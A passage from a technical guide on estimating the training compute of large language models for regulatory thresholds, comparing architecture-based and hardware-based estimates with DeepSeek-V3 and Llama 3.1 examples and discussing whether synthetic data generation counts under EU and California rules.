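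A developer that has to assume a utilization figure before the run could reasonably choose 40 percent. If every other input were exact, the estimate would stay inside the Commission's 30 percent margin as long as the true utilization was between 28 and 52 percent. Most recent figures are in that range, but the full range of 20 to 60 percent extends beyond it. Once the run has started, a measurement over a few hundred steps should replace the assumption.

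An MFU figure that the developer calculates from its own token count doesn't provide independent evidence. Multiplying it by N, H and L cancels the hardware terms and leaves tokens times operations per token, which is the architecture-based estimate.

### Why "GPU utilization" is the wrong number

The guidelines call U "GPU utilisation", but the similarly named percentage in NVIDIA's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, is the share of time in which the chip was running any program. It can read 100 percent while most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle.

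DeepSeek's measurements illustrate how a busy chip loses time. Zhao and colleagues report that each training step took 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds when chips waited for their turn in the sequence of layers. During training, up to 20 of each GPU's processor blocks handled communication with other chips instead of calculating. When software that waits for or forwards data runs on the GPU itself, the monitoring tool shows the chip as busy.

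If the tool shows 98 percent utilization and the MFU is 40 percent, using the tool's figure makes the estimate almost two and a half times too high. A developer that had used 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then believe it had passed the European threshold for systemic risk.

### Recomputation

Recomputation saves memory by repeating calculations from the forward pass. If the program repeats all of them, it runs the forward pass twice, and each token costs

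2 + 2 + 4 = 8

operations per parameter instead of 6.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) includes these repeated operations, while MFU leaves them out. With full recomputation, a run with an MFU of 40 percent has an HFU of 53 percent. Many programs recalculate only the results that take up the most memory. If they repeat a fraction r of the forward pass, HFU is (6 + 2r)/6 times MFU, so repeating a quarter of it makes HFU about 8 percent higher than MFU.

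Performance counters on the chip count every operation, so a utilization figure based on them is an HFU. If the training run used full recomputation, entering the HFU in the formula overstates the compute by a third of the true total. That is a quarter of the reported total, so this error alone would stay within the Commission's 30 percent margin but leave little room for any other.

The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude these operations from the count. The Forum reasons that they replace stored information and don't make the model more capable.

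Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to the exclusion. They want developers to count all the compute they use in developing the final system, including operations that aren't needed in theory, such as multiplications by zero. They argue that narrow rules let developers leave out substantial parts of the work and report less compute than they used.

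The case for excluding recomputation itself seems stronger. Two developers could train identical models on identical data, and under Casper and colleagues' rule the one with less memory would report up to a third more compute. A developer would also probably struggle to disguise useful training as recomputation, since the repeated operations only reproduce numbers the program has already calculated. The objection is stronger for whole activities that a narrow rule leaves out, such as training a separate teacher model. Casper and colleagues' rule would be easier to apply, though, because engineers could take the total from hardware counters without working out which operations were repeats. A developer that logs the repeated operations separately can report the total with or without them.

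### The DeepSeek-V3 example

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of the formula because DeepSeek published its parameter count, token count, chip-hours and utilization. The company trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same peak 16-bit and 8-bit throughput as the H100.

Zhao and colleagues report a throughput of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54.3 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's figure is 2.664 million, which is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours it gives for each trillion tokens. DeepSeek therefore appears to have calculated the published hours from throughput, counting only productive time. Treating them as reserved hours and subtracting time lost to failures would make the compute total too low.

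With 37 billion active parameters, 6ND comes to 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 343 TFLOP/s per chip, which is 34.6 percent of the 16-bit peak and 17.3 percent of the 8-bit peak. The developer can recover the right total from either percentage, as long as they multiply it by the corresponding peak.

DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplications in 8 bits but states its utilization against the 16-bit peak, so even a careful reader might mistakenly pair that utilization with the 8-bit peak. The table shows the operation counts that different combinations of peak and utilization give for the same chip-hours.

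| Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilization | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 989 (16-bit) | 34.6% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,979 (8-bit) | 17.3% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 989 (16-bit) | 17.3% | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 1,979 (8-bit) | 34.6% | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 3,958 (8-bit with sparsity) | 34.6% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

The wrong pairing doubles or halves the estimate. Also using the sparse peak quadruples the estimate, which puts DeepSeek-V3 above the European threshold for systemic risk.

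DeepSeek's published utilization is higher than 34.6 percent because it includes attention. Zhao and colleagues give 38.9 percent if they count only comparisons with earlier tokens, and 43.7 percent if they count the whole attention matrix, including the unused comparisons with later tokens. At the reported throughput, these correspond to about 250 and 281 billion operations per token, so the unused half of the matrix accounts for 31 billion. The used half takes the same number of operations, and subtracting it from 250 billion leaves 219 billion for the parameters, close to the 222 billion expected from 6 × 37 billion.

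Attention raises the pre-training total from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and counting the unused half of the attention operations would raise it to about 4.2 × 10^24. A utilization figure is usable only if its source states which peak it refers to and how attention is counted.

### Every operation counts the same

Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes less circuitry and energy than multiplying two 16-bit numbers, but the European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same for floating-point and integer operations, because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability. Erben and colleagues report that if two models take the same number of operations, the one with higher precision performs only marginally better.

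Under this rule, the number format affects how quickly the count rises, but not the total for a given model and number of tokens. 10,000 H100s need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, and less than 15 days at 40 percent of the 8-bit peak. A developer that switches to 8 bits halfway through a run and keeps the planned end date can therefore finish with many more operations than it first estimated.

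The rule is less clear for formats that aren't floating-point. California's threshold explicitly includes integer operations, but the AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations, and the Commission's sentence about precision doesn't mention integers. Until the Commission clarifies this, counting integer operations is the safer choice.

This question matters most for one-bit networks such as BitNet, whose weights can only be plus or minus one. Multiplying a number by such a weight only keeps or flips its sign, so the chip could skip the multiplication and only add. Erben and colleagues suggest that the compute for these networks might fall from 6ND to as little as 0.16ND. They base this number on energy use. In the figures they cite, ordinary 16-bit arithmetic uses 7.66 units of energy and BitNet's uses 0.20. The first is about 38 times the second, and 6 divided by 38 is 0.16.

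An energy ratio can't be converted into a number of operations in this way, because an 8-bit addition is still one addition even if it uses a small fraction of the energy of a 16-bit one. The same study recommends counting every operation performed equally, whatever its precision. Its footnote also describes the result as an estimate for inference (running a finished model), although the factor of 6 it starts from is for training.

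Counting operations directly gives a much higher number. In the forward pass, each one-bit weight still requires an addition, so the count falls from 2N to N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. Passing the errors back to earlier layers uses the same weights, so it also falls from 2N to N. Calculating the weight updates stays at 2N because it multiplies each layer's inputs by its errors, and neither is a one-bit number. The total over D training tokens is therefore 4ND if the hardware skips the multiplications, but it remains 6ND on chips that treat the weights as ordinary numbers.

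For a hypothetical one-bit model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, 6ND is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 4ND is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so whether the model passes the European systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP could depend on the choice of hardware. The energy-based formula gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and a developer relying on that figure would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to monitor.

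## Why the two estimates differ, and by how much

A developer that makes both estimates for the same model will rarely get the same number twice. The best published measure of the gap comes from Erben and colleagues, who compared both estimates for 23 models in Epoch AI's database. On average the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression of one on the other had an R² of 0.897, so one estimate accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the other.

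The regression's high R² can still leave sizeable errors in individual estimates. Models in such databases differ in compute by many orders of magnitude, so even a rough method ranks them roughly correctly. If the regression used logarithms, as is usual for this kind of data, and the models' compute had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, an R² of 0.897 would mean a typical error of about a factor of two.

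Erben and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* for the finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when the researcher has to guess some of the inputs. Their own numbers, an average ratio of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68 across 23 models, don't fit that limit well. If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, the standard deviation couldn't be much above 0.5 within the limit, so at least one model must have exceeded it. Twenty models with a ratio of 1.15 and three with a ratio of 3.1, for example, would produce almost exactly the published figures. If the same method's estimate is always the numerator, a standard deviation of 0.68 is possible within the limit, but only if nearly all the ratios are close to either 0.5 or 2. A factor of two is probably a large but ordinary disagreement rather than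 a maximum.

### What a sample of disclosed models can show

The comparison covers only models whose developers disclosed enough for both calculations, which excludes most leading models since 2023. Some inputs are estimates even for models in the database. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the database's documentation, explains that papers often don't state compute, model size or dataset size clearly, and that the database therefore records a confidence level for each estimate.

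Utilization is the weakest input. In an analysis of why training compute has grown, Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models. When utilization is unknown, it suggests assuming 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. If a language model's true utilization is between 20 and 60 percent, assuming 30 percent gives an estimate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the true compute, even if every other input is exact.

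Guesses of this kind may therefore explain a good part of the factor of 1.4. A developer can use its own logs instead of guessing, so it should expect a much smaller gap. If two estimates from those logs differ by a factor of 1.4, it should look for a mistake.

Specialists also disagree about which estimate to trust more. *Please Report Your Compute*, in Communications of the ACM, says that counting operations from the architecture is generally more accurate but that the hardware method is often easier for complex designs. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. (Jaime Sevilla co-wrote both papers.) A developer estimating its own compute doesn't need to keep the model's details secret from itself, and it knows its parameter and token counts almost exactly, so it makes sense to use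 the architecture-based estimate as the main figure and the hardware-based one as a check.

### Llama 3.1 405B, line by line

Meta's model card gives about 30.8 million H100 hours for training Llama 3.1 405B. At the chip's dense 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, those hours would come to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta's utilization of 38 to 43 percent reduces this to between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10 to 24 percent more than the 3.8 × 10^25 from 6ND.

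The utilization figures in Meta's paper on the model narrow the range. Utilization was 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384, and 38 percent for sequences of 131,072 tokens. These long sequences made up about 5 percent of the tokens but took roughly 8 percent of the time, because attention takes more operations at that length. The average for the whole run should therefore be between 40.7 and 42.6 percent, and the hardware-based estimate between 4.5 and 4.7 × 10^25.

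| Item | Contribution (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6ND | 3.79 |
| Attention | up to 0.28 |
| Idle hours counted as training | 0.04 to 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning | about 0.04 |
| Rounding of the utilization figures | ±0.05 |
| Sum of these items | 3.8 to 4.6 |
| Hardware-based estimate | 4.5 to 4.7 |

The range for idle hours comes from two sources. Erben and colleagues estimate that chip failures reduced the run's utilization by only about 1 percent. Meta says only that useful training took up more than 90 percent of a 54-day period, so failures and maintenance together could have taken up almost 10 percent.

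Erben and colleagues estimate fine-tuning compute by multiplying 9,000 steps by 16,000 examples per step and 1,000 tokens per example, at six operations per parameter per token. The result is 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1 percent of pre-training compute. They call the number of examples per step an educated guess based on the pre-training batch size.

The sum reaches the hardware-based estimate only if attention and idle time are both near the top of their ranges. This is plausible for attention, because Meta's utilization figures probably include it. At a length of 131,072 tokens, attention adds as much as 67 percent to the parameter operations. If Meta had left it out of its 38 percent utilization figure, the chips would have been running at about 63 percent of their peak, which is implausibly fast for a run of this size. The right comparison is therefore with the fuller architecture count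 of 4.07 × 10^25 operations, which leaves a gap of 9 to 13 percent of the hardware-based estimate.

Idle time, like waiting for repairs, could account for most of this gap, but so could other work on the same chips, such as evaluating the model or generating answers for fine-tuning. Both add hours without adding pre-training tokens, and the model card gives only a single total of hours, so an outsider can't separate them. Meta could do so from its job logs.

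### Why agreement can be meaningless

Dividing 4.07 × 10^25 by the 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP that the chips could have performed gives an average utilization of 37 percent over all 30.8 million hours. If Meta had published that figure, the hardware-based estimate would have matched the architecture-based one exactly, but it would not have been an independent check, because the utilization figure is itself calculated from the architecture-based estimate.

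When a developer calculates utilization from the token count, the chips, hours and peak speed cancel in the hardware formula, leaving only the architecture-based estimate. If the developer's count of operations per token is double the correct figure, both estimates are doubled too. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ only because Meta measured utilization over different hours from those on the model card. The gap therefore reflects how Meta used its chips' time and can't be used to check the operation count.

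To calculate utilization, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, counts six operations per active parameter per token, leaves out attention (about 2 percent of the total), and divides by the peak speed of NVIDIA's B300 chip. Utilization was 21 percent in steady pre-training but averaged 18 percent over all the steps, because the program ran slowly after each restart. Entering 18 percent in the hardware formula, with the time those steps took, returns 6ND, while entering 21 percent gives a result 17 percent higher. Neither result is an independent check on the parameter count, because both utilization figures already depend on it.

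*CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing infrastructure, has the same weakness for GPU runs. Its tool takes the parameter count from a description of the model and uses the total if the number of active parameters is missing. For DeepSeek-V3, this would multiply the calculated utilization by 18, to more than 600 percent, which is obviously wrong. For a model with three times as many total as active parameters, the figure might rise from 20 to 60 percent, and the error would be easy to mistake for excellent engineering.

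*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind on NVIDIA's own clusters. The training software reported 54.27 percent utilization for a job on 288 GPUs, apparently among the highest on the clusters, but measurements on the chips gave 25.58 percent. The software had ignored the model's latent-space projections, which convert its internal data into a more compact form, and had overstated the number of operations about threefold. The chip measurements also include recomputation and padding, which may explain why they were higher than 18 percent, a third of the reported figure. If the developer had estimated its training compute from that software, both methods would have given the same result, about three times too high.

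### Measuring operations on the chip

An independent check needs a utilization figure that doesn't depend on the model's architecture. Pedersen and colleagues calculate one from two readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide. The first is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are executing instructions. The second is the clock frequency, which the chip lowers when it gets too hot or draws too much power. Multiplying the first reading by the actual frequency as a fraction of the maximum gives the share of peak speed:

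utilization = share of active cycles × (actual frequency / maximum frequency).

If the tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the chip runs at 80 percent of its maximum frequency, utilization is 40 percent. The developer can use this figure in the hardware formula without knowing anything about the model.

The method leaves out arithmetic outside the tensor cores, but this is a very small share of a language model's arithmetic. Padding causes a larger error. The chip divides matrices into tiles of fixed size, and if a matrix doesn't fill its last tiles, the chip adds zeros and multiplies those too. For matrices with at least 4,096 rows and columns, the extra operations averaged 2 to 3 percent when the dimensions were multiples of 128, and around 5 percent when they weren't. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows and columns, the extra operations could exceed 50 percent.

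In tests with single matrix multiplications, where the researchers knew the true number of operations, the readings were within 2 percentage points of the true utilization after they corrected for the tiles. Agreement was weaker across 608 training jobs on H100s, where the readings had a correlation of 0.78 with the utilization that the software reported, and so explained only about 60 percent of the variation. Some of the disagreement came from two errors in the software's operation counts, which the comparison exposed. A developer should therefore investigate a large difference on its own run without assuming that the chip's reading is correct.

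The chip readings include recomputation, which the developer has to subtract. They give speed as a share of the peak, so the developer also has to choose the peak for the right number format. The chip's frequency can change several times a second, so the calculation needs an average over many readings.

On Google's TPUs, *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses operation counts that the compiler records when it translates the program for the chip. Checking a spreadsheet against these counts would reveal a wrong parameter count, but they are not measurements of what the chip did. The tool divides the counts by only the time when the counted operations were running, so the resulting utilization is too high to use with the full length of the run.

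Electricity use is a rougher check. Erben and colleagues suggest inferring hardware hours from the energy used in training, which can reveal missing hours. Converting energy to operations is harder. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that models of power use often rely on the busy-time percentage from tools such as nvidia-smi, a figure that doesn't measure arithmetic.

### What the size of the gap suggests

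Many common mistakes change one estimate by a characteristic factor, so the ratio between the two estimates is often a clue to which mistake was made.

| Hardware estimate ÷ architecture estimate | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 1.02 to 1.25 | Idle hours, or attention missing from the architecture count |
| About 1.33 | Utilization includes full recomputation |
| About 2 or 0.5 | Peak speed for the wrong number format, or the sparse peak |
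| About 2.5 | Share of active time used as utilization |
| About 3 | Architecture count covers only the forward pass |
| Below 0.2 | Total parameters used for a model with few active ones |

Two mistakes can cancel each other, so a ratio near 1 is weaker evidence that both estimates are right than a ratio near 2 is that at least one is wrong. The table also works only if the utilization figure doesn't come from the same architecture count.

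Erben and colleagues describe the hardware-based estimate as a natural ceiling because it covers all the computation on the chips, whether or not a rule counts it. This holds only if the hours include every stage of training and utilization is measured on the chips. If a developer uses only the pre-training hours and calculates utilization from 6ND, the estimate omits everything that 6ND omits.

They also propose that a regulator treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That limit may be sensible for detecting deception, but it is far too loose for finding errors. Of the mistakes in the table, only confusing total with active parameters could make the estimates differ by more than that. A developer can derive a stricter limit from the Commission's margin of error.

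### The 30 percent margin

The European Commission accepts any estimation method, provided that, in the provider's best judgement, all errors combined come to no more than 30 percent of the reported estimate. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainty.

The percentage is calculated from the estimate, not the true total, so it allows a larger overestimate than underestimate. If the true total is exactly 10^25 FLOP, a provider's estimate may be up to 23 percent too low or 43 percent too high, which gives the inconclusive range described earlier, from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 FLOP.

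The threshold stays at 10^25 despite the 30 percent margin of error that the Commission allows. Suppose a provider's best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 and it treats the 30 percent as two standard deviations of a normal distribution. The model then has about a 36 percent chance of being over the threshold, so the estimate is poor evidence that the model is exempt, even though it meets the Commission's standard of accuracy.

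The margin also limits how far apart two acceptable estimates can be. If both are within 30 percent of the truth, the larger can be at most 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86, times the smaller. If the ratio is higher, at least one of them fails the Commission's standard, and the developer has to find out which. Llama 3.1 405B meets the standard easily, since a reported total of 3.8 × 10^25 would allow a true total of up to 4.9 × 10^25, which is above even the highest hardware-based estimate.

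The Commission lets the provider choose its method, and for a smaller run that choice could determine whether the reported figure is over the threshold. If the hardware-based estimate is 20 percent higher than the 6ND estimate, the two fall on different sides of the threshold whenever 6ND gives between 8.3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

### Reporting both and averaging them

Erben and colleagues propose removing that choice by requiring providers to report both estimates and comparing an average of the two with the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines don't require this, but a developer could do so voluntarily.

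The study is inconsistent about which average to use. Its main text specifies the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two estimates. Its annex specifies the harmonic mean, which is twice the product divided by the sum. For an architecture-based estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 and a hardware-based one of 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by the average factor of 1.4, the results are:

- geometric mean: √(8.5 × 11.9) × 10^24 = 1.006 × 10^25 FLOP
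- harmonic mean: 2 × 8.5 × 11.9 / (8.5 + 11.9) × 10^24 = 9.92 × 10^24 FLOP

The geometric mean is above the European threshold and the harmonic mean is below it. They differ by only 1.4 percent, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate, so the difference matters only for models very close to the threshold. The difference grows as the estimates move apart, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the lower estimate. The harmonic mean is 6 percent below the geometric mean when the estimates differ by a factor of two, and 20 percent below when they differ by a factor of four.

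Averaging the estimates is a more serious problem than the choice of mean. Erben and colleagues point out that the geometric mean of two estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4 is within a factor of 1.18 of each, but it may be further than that from the true total. Averaging reduces random errors, but most of the errors described above are mistakes in one estimate. If the correct total is 3.3 × 10^24 and the other estimate is twice that because someone used the 8-bit peak, the geometric mean is 4.7 × 10^24, which is 41 percent too high, whereas correcting the peak would remove the error entirely.

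Equal weights are also hard to justify when one estimate is much more accurate than the other. If the architecture count is accurate to 5 percent and an independent hardware estimate to 20 percent, standard inverse-variance weighting gives the architecture count 94 percent of the weight. If the hardware estimate uses a utilization figure derived from 6ND, the two estimates aren't independent, and averaging them adds no information.

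A fixed average could also let a provider lower its reported compute by choosing a convenient assumption. For example, a provider with a careful architecture count of 1.3 × 10^25 could assume low utilization and report a hardware-based estimate of 7.5 × 10^24. The two estimates differ by a factor of 1.73, which is within the ordinary range of disagreement, and their geometric mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

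Erben and colleagues also use the 18 percent to justify a second rule. They round it up to 20 percent and suggest that providers needn't track activities in detail if these together use less than that share of the training compute. They reason that omissions of this size would disappear in the measurement error. But omissions always lower the total, whereas measurement errors can also raise it.

An itemized account avoids most of these difficulties. Casper and colleagues want developers to list each activity with its calculation, the evidence for any estimate and the resulting compute, and regulators to publish the margins of error they will tolerate. For a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, the account would list parameter operations, attention and fine-tuning separately. It would also reconcile the chip-hours, with separate entries for repairs and evaluations. The developer would report the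 total for the lines the relevant law counts and use the hardware-based estimate to look for missing lines.

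## Which computation counts, and whether synthetic data does

A developer that itemizes its compute still has to decide which items to count. The published rules differ on this, most of all on synthetic data, which is training data that a model generated. Generating the data can take more compute than training on it, so counting that compute can push a model over a threshold.

### The European rule

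The AI Act explains what counts toward its 10^25 threshold only in *Recital 111*. Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. Under Recital 111, cumulative compute covers everything a developer does before deployment with the aim of making the model more capable. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

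The European Commission considers a complete list of what to count impossible because training methods vary so much and change so fast. Its guidelines instead give a general rule that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. This rule depends on what the compute achieved, whereas the recital's test depends on what the developer intended. If a developer generates a batch of data to improve the model and finds it useless, the Commission lets it leave that compute out.

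This broad rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP on data that took another 5 × 10^22 FLOP to generate. The model stays below 10^23 because generating the data updates no parameters.

The AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, based what counts partly on timing. It excluded activities before the large pre-training run, such as prototypes, small test runs and the search for good training settings, but counted activities that were part of training or fed directly into it, including synthetic data generation. The final guidelines instead exclude compute that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", regardless of when it was used.

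That wording doesn't make clear whether automated searches count. A developer might have software train hundreds of small models and use the results to set the large model's data mix, without anyone studying those results. Because no human learned anything from the small models, the exclusion doesn't obviously apply. Training small models takes little compute, so a developer near the threshold would do better to include it than to argue that it's excluded.

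### Narrower and wider tests

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test. A computation counts if it updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Active learning is an example of the second case, since the model's current performance determines which data it trains on next.

Erben and colleagues apply the test to Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One stage of its training was direct preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair. Several models wrote the answers and another graded them. Other developers could train on the same graded pairs, so Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to write and grade them. The method also needs the probabilities that the model gave each answer before this stage began. These probabilities are of no use for any other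 model, so the compute used to calculate them counts. Adding the training itself gives eight operations per parameter per token, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP for 150 million tokens. The model's full training took about 80,000 times as much.

A stage this small would fall under their 20 percent rule for minor activities. The provider would only have to certify that its minor activities together stay below 20 percent of the total, though the regulator could still ask about any of them, since a stage that uses little compute can have a large effect on what a model can do. The rule is risky close to a threshold. If the untracked activities make up just under 20 percent of the total, a provider that tracks 8 × 10^24 FLOP has really used almost 10^25. The Commission's guidelines contain no similar allowance. The 30 percent margin in the guidelines is for uncertainty in the estimate, not for activities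 that the provider chose to omit.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* starts by defining what counts as one model. If a developer joins several separately trained models and trains the combination further, the result is one model and all the compute counts toward its total. A chatbot and a safety filter that were never trained together are two models with separate totals, even if users always encounter them as one product. The Forum doesn't mention synthetic data.

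Casper and colleagues propose the widest count, which includes creating and curating datasets and training other models whose outputs the final model learns from. They exempt open resources that the developer obtained for free, and activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify the second exemption in an auditable report. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety work, because it is hard to separate from other training and can make a model more capable. Under the Commission's guidelines, which have no such exemption, refusal training counts because it updates the model's parameters.

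California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention data generation, evaluations or experiments. It most naturally covers only compute that changes the model's own parameters, though a court might read the phrase "trained using" more broadly.

### Evaluations, experiments and failed trials

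The tests differ on three kinds of work that every large developer does.

| Test | Evaluations | Exploratory experiments | Failed data-generation trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No, if purely diagnostic | No, if only people learn from them | No, if the developer discards the results |
| Erben and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not mentioned | No, for discarded versions or branches | Not mentioned |
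| Casper and colleagues | Yes, unless they serve only to reduce risk | Yes, though basic research is a grey area | Yes, by implication |
| California | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare experiments to published research, which also helps later models without anyone adding its compute to their totals. Casper and colleagues object to such exclusions but concede that nobody can cleanly assign basic research to a particular model. An experiment that leads to a better training method helps every later model the company trains, and adding its full compute to each would make the totals hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues propose that the developer justify each omission in its itemized account, which seems more workable than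 a rule that settles every case.

Compute that would otherwise be excluded counts once its output is used in training. If a developer runs its model on a set of mathematics problems to measure its ability, the compute is diagnostic. If it then saves the correct solutions and trains on them, the same compute has produced synthetic data. Job logs usually record why an engineer started a job, which may have little to do with how its output was later used. A developer therefore needs to trace its training data back to the jobs that produced it.

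### What generating data costs

Generating text takes only forward passes. If the generator has N active parameters and produces G tokens, including any that the developer later throws away, the cost is

C ≈ 2NG.

The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic tokens that are later discarded, if the data isn't publicly accessible. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10.

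Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training costs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Two trillion of those tokens are synthetic. To get them, the developer generated 20 trillion tokens with a larger model, which has 200 billion active parameters, and kept the best tenth. Generation cost

2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Generation counted (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
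|---|---|---|
| European Commission, private data | 8 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| European Commission, publicly accessible data | none | 6 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues | none | 6 × 10^24 |
| Casper and colleagues | 8 × 10^24, plus training the generator | more than 1.4 × 10^25 |

The model passes the European threshold only if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, including the tokens that the developer discarded. Generating the two trillion tokens that the developer kept took only 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and adding just that would bring the total to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

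For each token the developer keeps, generation costs 4 × 10^12 FLOP and training on it costs 6 × 10^11, almost seven times less. In general the ratio of generation to training is

(generator's parameters) / (3 × trained model's parameters × share kept).

Generating synthetic data takes a third as much compute as training on the same tokens, if the generator is the same size as the model and none of its output is filtered out. A large generator and a strict filter can make generation the largest part of the total compute.

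Generating synthetic data for real models has mostly taken less compute than in this example. Epoch AI, in an article written with policy specialists at Google DeepMind, puts the compute used to generate synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 at about 25 percent of the model's pre-training compute, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. An additional 25 percent would still take any model trained with more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP over the 10^25 threshold.

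A count of output tokens can also miss some of the compute. A generator that rewrites existing documents has to process the originals too, which doubles the number of operations if they are as long as the new versions. Models that reason at length before answering also produce tokens that the developer may never store. The Commission wants providers to count the forward passes for both.

Choosing the best samples takes compute too. A model that grades text uses about as many operations per token as a model of the same size that writes it. In the example, a grader with 200 billion active parameters would add another 8 × 10^24 FLOP by reading all 20 trillion tokens, and one with 10 billion would add 4 × 10^23. The Commission's passage on synthetic data mentions only the passes that generate the data, but the general rule appears to cover grading as well, because grading contributes to the data's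 quality.

The same question applies to models that filter ordinary web text. Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing, while Casper and colleagues count dataset curation. The Commission's annex doesn't mention filtering. A classifier with one billion parameters that reads 100 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3 percent of the training compute in the example, so a developer can usually include it without changing the outcome.

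### Discarded samples and failed experiments

The Commission counts discarded samples but not failed experiments in data generation, and a developer can describe some work as either. Suppose five methods each generated 4 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens, and the developer kept 2 trillion from the best method and nothing from the other four. If those four are treated as failed experiments, only 4 trillion tokens count, so generation comes to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the total to 7.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. If their output is treated as discarded samples, all 20 trillion tokens count and the total is 1.4 × 10^25, above the threshold.

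The reason behind the Commission's example suggests how to distinguish failed experiments from data selection. When a filter ranks 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the other 90 are part of the selection. When a developer abandons one method for another, the second would have produced the same data without the first, apart from what the engineers learned. By that reasoning, the four methods were failed experiments. A regulator might still doubt that a developer needs 4 trillion tokens to discover that a method doesn't work. The developer's case is much stronger if it kept each trial small and produced data at scale only after choosing a method. Recording in advance which jobs are trials also helps.

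### Whether generation should count

The Commission's case for counting synthetic data generation rests mainly on the recital, which names it. A practical argument is that if only training counted, a developer near the threshold could shift compute from training to data generation, because the same compute can improve a model through either longer training or better data.

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out reusable synthetic data, meaning data that doesn't depend on the state of the model in training. They see generating it as a separate process, closer to building a dataset than to training, since the developer can store the data and use it years later for entirely different models. But a pre-trained model is also reusable, and pre-training counts under every test. Reuse makes it harder to divide the compute between models, but it doesn't make the data less valuable to any one of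 them.

They also point out that synthetic data resembles human writing, so an auditor would struggle to find it in a dataset, let alone identify the model that generated it. This is a serious problem for outside verification but much less of one for the developer's own estimate, because the developer knows which data it generated. For a similar reason, the Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public data.

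Their argument about filtering is stronger. One developer might generate 10 answers and keep the best, while another generates 100 and keeps the best, so similar training examples can represent very different amounts of compute. Erben and colleagues say this makes it impossible to set a consistent amount of compute per sample. A developer with good logs doesn't need one, because it can add up the compute for everything it generated. But filtering makes that total a worse measure of capability. In the example, a developer that could get equally good data by keeping a fifth of what it generates instead of a tenth would need to generate only 10 trillion tokens. Its total would fall from 1.4 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP, although the finished model would be just as capable.

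Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital's wording goes against their recommendation. Whatever the merits of their proposal, that wording settles in practice whether private synthetic data counts under the AI Act, because a provider that left it out would have to persuade the Court of Justice to disregard an example the recital names.

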